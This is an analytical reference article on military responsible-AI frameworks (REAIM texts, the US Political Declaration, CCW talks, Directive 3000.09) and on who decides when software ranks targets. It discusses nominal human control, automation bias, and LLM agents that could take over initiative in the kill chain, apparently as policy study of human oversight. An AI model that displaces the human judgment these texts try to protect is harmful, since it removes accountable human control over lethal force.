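# Military responsible AI frameworks and the division of decisions between humans and machines

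## What military responsible AI frameworks are and what it means to share a decision with a machine

A military responsible AI framework is a set of principles, rules or procedures by which a state, an alliance or a summit says it will develop and use military artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. Two frameworks from 2023 won broad support: the Call to Action from the first REAIM summit (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) in The Hague, and a Political Declaration that the United States drew up and some fifty other states endorsed. Such frameworks apply to weapons and to the software that armed forces use to sift intelligence, plan operations and pick targets. Those who adopt them promise human oversight and accountability. How far they keep that promise depends on who, or what, makes the decisions in practice, which is hard to establish.

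### One target, several deciders

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) imagines an intelligence analyst who has orders to supply ten priority targets in a given area. The analyst writes a careful request to an AI platform, much as someone might ask a chatbot for restaurants in a city, and gets a list back. We can extend the example by supposing that the software has ranked the ten targets and that an officer reviews the list and approves the top one.

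The officer formally decided on that target, but chose from the ten places the software ranked highest and never saw the eleventh. The analyst set the terms of the search without picking any of the results. The ranking came from a model that engineers had built earlier, using data that other people had labelled, and a more senior commander had decided that a unit in this war could rely on it. If any of these contributions had been different, the officer might have approved a different building.

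Armed forces already work in roughly this way. The US military's Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer moves a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click", and another workflow then generates courses of action. According to officials cited by Breaking Defense (2026), Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of air war against Iran, or about 340 a day. The figure does not show how many of those targets software had proposed.

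The officer's approval is one step in what US doctrine calls the joint targeting cycle. DiNapoli describes six steps. The commander sets objectives; staff develop targets by finding and analysing candidates; planners match weapons and other capabilities to them; the commander decides; forces carry out the decision; and analysts assess the result. Unplanned targets go through a quicker sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Both processes depend on collecting intelligence and identifying targets, which involve so much data that AI is an attractive tool for the work.

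Software that helps with this work is a decision-support system, which analyses data or recommends options, such as possible targets, to a person who makes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The difference matters because the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, excludes systems that are not weapons. The directive therefore does not cover software that nominates targets unless the software is part of a weapon, and DiNapoli finds no other public US rule for such software.

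Decision support can also come close to full automation. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes on software that a force can automate so that an operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. This still counts as decision support because a person approves the target, but much of what happens before and after the approval can be automated.

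### What the loop labels leave out

Officials usually describe the human role with three phrases, which *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) defines. A person *in* the loop must authorise the use of force. A person *on* the loop supervises a system that can detect targets and fire on them by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. When people are *out of* the loop (or "off" it), the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

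DiNapoli finds the image of the loop in a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. This works well enough for a machine with one task. When there are several decisions, whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control. If the process in question is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because they steer and can switch the function off. If the process is keeping a safe distance from the car in front, the driver only monitors it and is on the loop. Similarly, if the loop for the target list is drawn around the approval, the officer is in it. If it is drawn around the ranking, nobody is in it, though the analyst might count as on it.

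The labels also set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop as fully as someone who checks the evidence. An operator certifies the target for the US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who thought that such involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". Air defence crews in general often have only a couple of seconds to authorise or refuse the use of force, according to Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*.

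In notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) uses the term "nominal human control" for situations in which people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. The main example in the notes is decision-support systems, where the operator has the final say over a target, but this alone does little to guarantee real control. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

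People who think in terms of loops also tend to focus on whoever was closest to the event. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigators blamed the crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Yet DiNapoli, citing press reports, notes that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who had developed or deployed the technology faced any known consequences. A steering console is very different from a target list, but an inquiry into a bad strike could make the same mistake if it examined only the officer's actions.

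### The argument that agency is distributed

In *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* (April 2024), Bode and Nadibaidze of the University of Southern Denmark start from human-machine interaction, which covers everything that passes between people and a system, including what it shows them, what they can change and how much time they have. Militaries want AI chiefly because it processes large amounts of data quickly, so people share cognitive tasks with it, such as recognising or comparing things. Bode and Nadibaidze argue that any decision made this way combines human and machine decision-making.

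They expect distributed agency, in which a decision results from human and machine contributions together and nobody can credit it wholly to either. They do not think the machine gains exactly what the person gives up. Interaction opens some possibilities to people and closes others. In an example from Bode's 2025 brief, a decision-support system lets an analyst search for patterns in more data than any staff could read, but its outputs lack the context needed to make sense of human behaviour. Human factors researchers have also documented for decades that people who work with complex automated systems often understand poorly what the system is doing, lose track of the situation and perform badly when they suddenly have to step in.

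The step to "any decision" is rather hasty. An officer who runs a spelling checker before signing an order has also interacted with software, but it would be odd to say that the officer shared the decision with it. Bode's 2025 brief addresses this by treating distributed agency as a spectrum. Some practices leave most of the agency with the person and others give most of it to the machine, which matters less when the task is processing data than when it is nominating targets.

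*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and drone swarms, draws on earlier research by Merel Ekelhof to argue that targeting already spreads human agency across its steps, with no single actor in full control, even when nothing is autonomous. The paper therefore treats distributed responsibility as an extension of existing practice. That seems right, and it narrows what AI changes. A superior or a court can ask human staff why they ranked the targets as they did, but when software does the ranking, there may be no such person to ask.

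Newer software could take over much more of the decision. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps towards a goal. A commander might tell such an agent that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent would choose which sensors to task, weigh conflicting reports and return a probable answer. Initiative and interpretation would then have moved to the software, and Davidovic argues that human judgment in that part of the process becomes ineffectual. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes developing agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

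In their 2024 essay, Bode and Nadibaidze credit the frameworks with widening the debate. Diplomats in Geneva had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons for a decade. The REAIM summit and the US declaration also covered decision support and other uses in which people and software work together and no human is clearly out of the loop.

Bode and Nadibaidze argue that responsible AI has remained a "floating signifier", a term that parties can interpret to suit their interests. Most participants in The Hague agreed that being responsible was important, but not on how to achieve it. The texts share the themes of international law, accountability, human oversight and training, but they don't specify which forms of human-machine interaction are appropriate. Bode and Nadibaidze add that this ambiguity is an opportunity for those who prefer political declarations and guidelines to a treaty.

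This claim concerns the texts of early 2024, and the support for it is fairly light. The essay is short, does not go through the documents clause by clause, and is presented as initial thinking for a new research project, the Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction*, which runs until July 2028. States have also kept writing such texts. The REAIM summits in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026 came later, as did the current draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which by Bode's own account in June 2026 lists specific measures to implement human judgment and control. The criticism may no longer apply, or it may apply only to some texts, and checking this requires reading their wording.

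### Human agency, control and judgment

When several contributors share a decision, one needs a way to tell whether a particular person's part in it is meaningful. Bode's writings alone contain several definitions of human agency, from "the ability to make choices and act" to longer ones, and *Who acts?* (2026), a conference paper, still calls the concept under-theorised in research on military AI. The most usable definition is in the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that Bode's team wrote with 49 military, legal, technical, political and civil-society specialists. It defines agency as a capacity with three parts, all of which a person needs.

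The person must be able to "understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in a relevant context". For the target list, the analyst and the officer would need to know what data the ranking uses and in what conditions it tends to go wrong, though they need not be able to read the code.

The person must also be able to "deliberate and decide upon suitable actions in a timely manner". An officer with an hour for one target can do this, but an officer with fifty targets to clear in the same hour probably cannot.

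Finally, the person must be able to "act in a way that can impact the use of the system". The officer should be able to send the list back, ask for other evidence or take the software out of use. A button marked "approve" allows little of this. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025), an earlier document from the same project, warns against reducing human decisions to a veto or a nominal approval.

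The two older terms in this debate are judgment and control. The US standard requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack. Many states, the Red Cross and campaigners prefer meaningful human control, under which people must keep real influence over each use of force. States have never agreed on what such control requires. DiNapoli compares four proposals from outside organisations and finds that three of them require some ability to intervene. In the fourth, the Center for a New American Security instead asks for informed decisions, a properly designed and tested weapon, and trained operators.

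Agency in the AutoPractices sense overlaps with both judgment, which mostly means deliberating, and control, which mostly means affecting the system's use. The term is useful because it describes a particular person's situation and separates things that can fail independently. For example, a commander may have full power to stop a strike but not know why the software proposed it, while an analyst who knows the software well may have only twenty seconds to decide. DiNapoli defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system's outcomes and shape them. That covers the commander's lack of understanding but not the analyst's lack of time.

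The AutoPractices Project does not specify how much foresight is reasonable or how many minutes count as timely, so a government could adopt its definition and remain about as vague as before. The project also assumes that people act in good faith, but an officer who means to break the law can have all three capacities in full.

### Whether software has any agency to share

One objection to distributed agency is that only people have agency, and that talk of machines having some of it gives people an excuse. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the Future of IR*, argues that artificial agents lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires, and that conflating different kinds of agency erodes responsibility. The law of war supports this objection, since only natural persons can carry out the duties it places on states. Researchers call the danger the "responsibility gap", which *Red Lines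 and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) explains as a spreading of agency that obscures who is responsible. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, says the pressing risk is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for surrendering responsibility.

Bode and Nadibaidze argue that any "AI agency" is the result of human activity that has become invisible by the time someone uses the system. Programmers set the parameters, workers labelled the training data, and that data came from other people's lives. In a 2025 brief, Bode goes further and calls the notion of a machine agency separate from human processes problematic, because a system's design embodies its makers' choices, which are often moral.

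This adequately answers Erskine, because Bode uses "agency" in a thin sense, for whatever takes part in producing an outcome. One can accept that a ranking algorithm helped to select a building without believing that it is a moral agent. The worry about responsibility is harder to dispel. If a few hundred programmers, labellers, buyers and commanders contributed to a decision, perhaps none of them will answer for it. But insisting that the officer alone decided makes the officer what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a process that he or she barely influenced.

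*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) contains a sensible rule for this situation: AI can take over a person's tasks but never the responsibility, which people may redistribute among themselves but cannot eliminate. The paper leaves open who must redistribute it, and a framework is an obvious place to specify that.

### Four questions to put to a framework

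The following test is original to this reference, but it builds on the AutoPractices definition of human agency. It adds what a reader would need to know before relying on a text.

1. Who holds each decision? In the opening case there are at least four: whether to field the software, how it ranks, what to ask it, and whether to approve the result.
2. Can that person exercise it? Here the three parts of the definition apply directly: understanding, time to deliberate, and the power to change what happens.
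3. Which systems does the framework cover? Neither "autonomous weapon system" nor "decision-support system" has a universally agreed definition, and a rule for weapons may not reach the software that drew up the list.
4. Who checks compliance? A capacity that exists in a manual may be missing in a command post at night, and someone has to be in a position to notice.

A rule that a human must approve every target specifies who decides at one step of the targeting cycle. An officer could comply with it by approving 340 targets a day from a list that nobody in the room could explain.

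## Reading the international texts for what they say about human roles

International texts on military AI are short, and what they establish about the human role usually depends on a few words in each clause. To find out who decides what, a reader can check each clause for its verb, the person it names, the systems it covers and its qualifiers.

The verb in a commitment shows how much a state has committed to. A state that undertakes to "ensure" something has promised a result, one that will "promote" it has promised an effort, and one that will "consider" it has promised very little. The text may assign a role to an official of a certain rank, to an unspecified "human" or to nobody at all, and it may cover only weapons or any military software. Qualifiers such as "appropriate" and "as applicable" leave part of the commitment to someone's discretion, usually the state's.

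Qualifiers such as "appropriate" can be legitimate, because a gun crew with two seconds to stop a rocket and a planning staff with a week cannot work under the same rule. The US standard in Directive 3000.09 also relies on the word "appropriate". The important questions are who decides what is appropriate and on what grounds.

### Clauses from 2019 and 2023

The Political Declaration of 2023 contains an unusually specific clause about people. In the version Bode quotes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, the state seeks to ensure that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" how it develops and deploys military AI. "Ensure" is a strong verb, but it applies to oversight, which is a smaller role than deciding. The clause is broad enough to cover software that ranks targets, and it gives no standard for judging whether oversight is effective or appropriate.

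In the opening example of the target list, this clause covers the senior commander who let the unit rely on the software, but not obviously the analyst who wrote the request or the officer who approved the building as a target.

In the REAIM Call to Action, also from 2023, states speak of ensuring "human oversight of the use of AI systems". This comes closer to the officer's role because it concerns use, but it doesn't specify who must oversee that use or how closely. A minister or a private with a tablet would satisfy the clause, and an officer who approves 340 targets a day could probably claim to be overseeing the software too.

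The oldest of these texts is a 2019 list of guiding principles from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Its key phrase is "human-machine interaction", which must be of sufficient quality. The principle Bode cites does not name a person, and the group's remit covers autonomous weapons but not software that draws up a list for an officer. Still, the phrase is better than "oversight" in one respect, because it directs attention to the screen and the time available, while "oversight" suggests a person standing apart from the machine and watching it.

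Bode concludes that human control has become a "soft legal norm", which states accept in general terms without having settled what quality of control they mean. Bode adds that practice defines that quality instead. Some 89 states operate air defence systems, and since the 1960s designers have automated more and more of the operator's work. In the French Crotale, software carries out all the detection and tracking, and the operator has limited time to override its choice. If states already treat this as normal, a word like "appropriate" does have some meaning, but armies and manufacturers gave it that meaning without public debate.

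The Blueprint for Action followed at the Seoul summit in 2024, and states made no legal commitment in it. When they met again in A Coruña in February 2026, they described both the Call to Action and the Blueprint as principles and said it was time to put them into practice.

### What the 2026 text adds

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* has 28 paragraphs, of which paragraph 12, on decision-support systems, is the most relevant here. According to paragraph 12, these systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Human involvement should be "appropriate", and the paragraph lists factors for determining what is appropriate: the operational context, the function, the technical characteristics of the system, the risks and benefits, and "human factors such as training and fatigue".

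Paragraph 12 mentions decision support by name, which none of the older clauses quoted above does. A government that has endorsed it can no longer deflect questions about its targeting software by pointing out that the software is not an autonomous weapon. The reference to fatigue is also useful, because an operator's tiredness depends on the hour and the length of the shift, while a system's technical characteristics stay much the same from day to day. A commander who takes the paragraph seriously therefore can't settle the question of human involvement just once, when the system arrives.

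However, the verbs are weaker than they first appear. In paragraph 7 the states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do everything that follows, and paragraph 12 opens with "Emphasise". The states are therefore inviting stakeholders to emphasise that decision support should not replace judgment, not promising that it won't. "Replace" is also difficult to test. If an officer approves every item on a list after a glance at each, the software has arguably replaced the officer's judgment, even though the officer signed off on every strike. Paragraph 12 sets no threshold for deciding such cases.

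Paragraph 13 is firmer, using the verb "ensure", and covers both the people who operate AI and those above them in the chain of command. Both groups should understand what a system can and cannot do and go through a "structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use". An inspector could check whether that phase took place. The paragraph also calls for relevant personnel to take part in development and testing, which would give future users some say before the design is fixed. It does not specify how long the training should last or who certifies that someone has passed.

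Paragraph 19 lists interface design alongside doctrine and rules of engagement as a means of ensuring accountability for decisions. This is sensible, since an officer who sees only a confidence score and an "approve" button has little to deliberate about. But in paragraph 27 the states merely ask others to "invite industry" to address design problems in human-machine interaction. Industry is one of the stakeholders invited in paragraph 7, so companies are among those being asked to invite industry. This places a very light duty on the engineers who decide how a list is ranked and displayed, though they may have more influence over the outcome than anyone else.

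Paragraph 20 encourages states to define chains of command clearly enough to establish individual responsibility for operations and for "relevant functions across the life cycles" of a system. If a navy applied this to a collision like that of the USS John S. McCain, it would have to identify who was responsible for the steering console as well as who was on the bridge. The text uses only the verb "encourage" here, and states need only "consider" measures such as digital forensics and after-action reviews.

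Some of the more technical paragraphs could support human judgment as much as those that mention it. Under paragraph 15, testing should tie each system to "defined use cases". If engineers had validated a model for finding vehicles in open desert, a unit that wanted to use it to rank buildings in a city would need new tests, and the commander would have a concrete reason to refuse that use until they were done. Paragraph 18 calls for audit trails and incident reporting, without which nobody could later reconstruct what an officer saw.

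### What it leaves unassigned

REAIM's 2026 text assigns none of the four decisions in the opening example, from fielding the software to approving the result. The only post it mentions is a "Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent", whom paragraph 21 encourages governments to appoint as a focal point. This person would coordinate between departments and with other countries, but the paragraph gives them no power to stop anything.

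The text covers understanding best, in paragraph 13. It is much weaker on time. Paragraph 12 lists fatigue among its factors, but no paragraph mentions how long a person should have to decide, and faster decisions appear only in paragraph 1, as a benefit of AI. On the power to act, the text includes nothing about an operator's right to reject a recommendation, ask for other evidence or switch the system off. The list of factors is open-ended, so a government could add these points, but it could also leave them out and still claim to have followed the text.

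It is reasonable for a document meant for dozens of armed forces to leave national rules to name ranks and set minutes, but less reasonable for it to omit any duty to fill in those details. The states could have asked each endorser to publish who holds each decision. Instead, in paragraph 23, they suggested sharing "appropriate information" on oversight arrangements, voluntarily and where national security permits.

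### The Global Commission's advice

The states also had more ambitious advice available. GC REAIM, the Global Commission that the Dutch government launched at the 2023 summit, published its findings as *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report sets out three guiding principles and five core recommendations. One principle is that institutions must support the people who develop and use AI, through training and through design that helps them understand the system, so that they can exercise "informed human agency".

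According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, the 2026 text broadly reflects the three principles but only two of the five recommendations. Those two concern grounding military AI in law and ethics, and national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. The states left out the other three, which were a legally binding commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, a permanent international dialogue, and a central network of experts.

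The nuclear omission is the most striking, because the nuclear decision is the only specific decision that the Commission insisted a human make. RSIS does not find the omission surprising. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk. The Commission's wording was also slightly inconsistent. It asked for agreement "at a legally binding level" but allowed states to pursue it through national policy declarations, which would not normally bind anyone else.

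The states improved on the Commission's advice about responsibility. The Commission wants engineers to build AI so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Read literally, this puts all the responsibility on the person nearest the event, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. Under paragraph 10 of the 2026 text, "States and individuals" are accountable for acts and omissions throughout a system's life, so a buyer who skipped a test could be held accountable as well as the officer who trusted the system's result.

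### Who endorsed the texts

The Commission counted 58 states that had endorsed the Call to Action and 63 that had endorsed the Blueprint. Only 35 of the 85 states attending the A Coruña summit had endorsed the new text when the summit closed on 5 February 2026, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS put the number at 40 three weeks later. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which is undated but evidently later, lists 45 states.

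The Commission counted support for the earlier texts long after their summits had ended, when latecomers had had time to join, so 45 is a fairer figure to compare with those totals than the widely reported 35. Even using 45, support fell by more than a quarter between the second text and the third. The Spanish list includes Ukraine, France, Britain and Pakistan, but not Russia, Israel or India.

Several attendees told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. Dawn also cites Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, as saying that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. If Afina is right, each extra detail about who decides what would have made the text more useful but probably led fewer states to sign it.

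According to RSIS, the United States had endorsed both earlier texts and China had endorsed the first. Both countries declined to endorse this one. News reports from the summit give no official American reason. The refusal came weeks after the Pentagon issued its January 2026 AI strategy. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates an explanation by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, in which he says that Washington fears international rules would slow deployment and erode its technical lead, and that it prefers to write rules with its allies. This interpretation comes from a rival country's press and should carry little weight on its own.

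China stated a position but did not explain its refusal. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, called for weapon systems to remain under human control at all times and for the United Nations to play its proper role in building rules on broad consensus. Jin suggests that Beijing found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the text would lock in the advantage of countries that were ahead. Taken at face value, Li's wording is stronger than anything in the document China turned down. But it has the same weakness as the Call to Action, since it does not specify who exercises the control or what they need to exercise it.

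The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would like responsible limits, but none wants to accept limits that its adversaries do not accept.

### The United Nations track

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025, both on AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. The second called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Some observers blamed this parallel UN process for the weak support in A Coruña. RSIS thinks that is misleading because the same two governments were behind both, and it sees the resolutions as a way to bring the summits' ideas to more states. Neither the resolutions nor the exchange created a duty to assign any particular decision to a person.

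States discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. The group adopted its report in early September 2026.

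The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The lawyer Aurel Sari illustrates the difference in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the old wording.

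The group's chair insisted that the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, different parts can contribute to different attacks, and the word "capable" might cover any part that could contribute, whether or not it does. States might then have to conduct a legal weapons review of software that nobody had thought of as a weapon.

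If the software that ranks the target list could send its first choice straight to a drone, it might fall under the definition even when an officer approved each strike. Software that could only display the list would be hard to include. Two armies with the same program could therefore have different obligations because they had connected it to other systems differently. The definition may still change in negotiation, but for now it is too unclear for a government to be sure whether its software is covered.

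The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). "Context appropriate" is again a qualifier, but here it modifies a requirement on weapons rather than a general hope. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the drafters had deleted a passage requiring the effects of such weapons to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". That passage would have specified what the responsible person needs to know, whereas "context appropriate" control does so only if one already assumes that ignorance is never appropriate.

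Negotiators then had to decide what to do with the elements. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that in October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of two years. Seven states had wanted to finish in 2027. At the review conference in Geneva in November, the 128 parties agreed to less than Schialer had proposed. Jurist reports that the expert group will elaborate an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

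The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Both the praise and the criticism are understandable. States agreed for the first time to draft something based on a common set of elements, but changing "protocol" to "instrument" put off the question that had divided them for a decade.

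### Binding rules or voluntary norms

The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to Jurist, most governments at the conference argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Supporters of new rules also fear a responsibility gap, because those laws place no duties on machines. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and complained that the January draft contained duties to preserve such control but no such ban.

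Russia replied that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies. This is correct, since a commander who launches a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians breaks the law today, whatever software it uses. But the general rules do not specify how well an officer must understand a recommendation or how many minutes they need to assess it, and practice is drifting on these points. Existing law could therefore be adequate for judging an attack afterwards but offer poor guidance on how to organise the work beforehand.

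A more serious objection to a treaty is that no one could verify compliance. Jin makes this point about military AI in general, since the systems are secret and each government suspects that others would cheat. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but a drone that needs an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Supporters can answer that states have the same trouble verifying voluntary promises, and that a legal duty at least gives a country's own courts, military lawyers and officers something to enforce. This second point is strongest in states where those people are independent enough to enforce the duty.

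The United States argued in Geneva for voluntary norms. The best case for them is that states can adopt them quickly, without the agreement of every military power, and that they can cover subjects a weapons treaty would probably miss. The 2026 REAIM text covers training, interfaces and decision support, and it opened for endorsement after a two-day summit rather than a decade of sessions. Voluntary texts have also attracted states that oppose a treaty, including the United States, which wrote one and endorsed two others.

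Governments can abandon voluntary norms. In February the United States declined a voluntary text that repeated much of what it had accepted before, though in November it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Its earlier endorsements show that a major power will sometimes accept such norms, but little obliges it to keep supporting them. Voluntary norms might still influence armies through training manuals and purchasing rules, and finding that influence would require looking inside individual countries rather than at a list of signatories.

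For someone concerned with target lists, what a text covers may matter more than whether it is legally binding. A protocol on lethal autonomous weapons could be fully binding and still not apply to an officer looking at a ranked list of ten buildings on a screen. The 2026 REAIM text applies to that officer but doesn't oblige anyone to give them more time. Before a binding treaty could apply to the officer, the Geneva definition would have to cover the software that produces such lists, though supporters of a treaty sometimes write as if only legal force were missing.

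### Scoring the clauses

The table applies the four questions to the wording discussed above. The scores for the 2019 and 2023 texts cover only the clause quoted from each, while those for the Pathways to Action cover all 28 paragraphs, so the rows do not rank whole documents.

| Text | Who holds each decision? | Can that person exercise it? | Which systems are covered? | Who checks compliance? |
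|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles (2019), on interaction | No: no person named | Partly: interaction must be of sufficient quality | Technologies for lethal autonomous weapons | No |
| Call to Action (2023), paragraph 12 | No: an unspecified human | No: oversight without conditions | AI systems in use | No |
| Political Declaration (2023), paragraph c | Partly: senior officials oversee development and deployment | No: "effectively", without conditions | Military AI capabilities | Partly: the same officials, within the state |
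| Pathways to Action (2026) | Partly: clear chains of command, but no decision assigned | Partly: training, fatigue and interfaces, but not time or the power to refuse | Military AI, including decision support | Partly: audit trails and reviews, but no outside body |

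## Reading national and alliance rules for who must decide

A government can give orders to its own officials, so it has less excuse for leaving the human role unassigned in its own rules than in a summit text. The most detailed public example of national rules is Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another rewrite, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

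The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is essentially a procedure for approving weapons. It lists duties under twelve headings, from the under secretary for policy to the commanders who run operations. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters on the day of its release that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

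### How the directive sorts weapons

The US Department of Defense counts weapons as autonomous if they can choose and attack targets by themselves once switched on. Some of these are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

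A specific target group is a discrete set of things, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. An operator who picks out six tanks on a road has therefore selected the targets, but one who sets a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the machine.

This test does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. A modern missile that finds its own way to the ship an officer chose is semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radars by itself, was arguably autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

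The word "intended" matters too. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If a force intends to use such a drone only in that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, but a change of procedure alone could make it autonomous. The directive addresses this by requiring combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run US operations, to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

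### Which decision the US standard covers

The central clause requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This duty applies to those who build and buy the weapon. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force must ensure that systems are designed this way and certify that operators are trained to use them. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

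Neither clause requires anyone to judge each attack, which an autonomous weapon by definition carries out by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", rather than manual control. If a commander releases a weapon at noon and it picks out a truck at 12.20, the commander exercised the required judgment at noon.

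The Pentagon itself has described the rule differently. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't use the phrase "in the loop", and the statement is wrong if the phrase has its usual meaning, that a human authorises each use of force.

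Two other rules are more precise. A weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. The interface must also be "readily understandable to trained operators". It must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system does, give feedback on the system's status, and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

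The interface rule provides some of the understanding and power to act that a person needs to exercise agency, but it sets no minimum time for deliberation. It also covers the state of the machine more than the evidence for a target, so an operator could know that the weapon was armed and searching without knowing why it had misidentified a truck as a missile launcher. Another clause calls for technologies and data that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people might be engineers in another country.

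### The senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. The process runs as follows.

1. The service or agency that wants the weapon works out which category it belongs to. It can ask a working group of Pentagon staff and lawyers whether a review is necessary.
2. If so, it sends a request to the office of the under secretary for policy before formal development begins.
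3. That under secretary, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. They must verify seven points, which include human judgment, limits of time and area, risks to people and things that are not targets, plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.
4. The service develops and tests the weapon.
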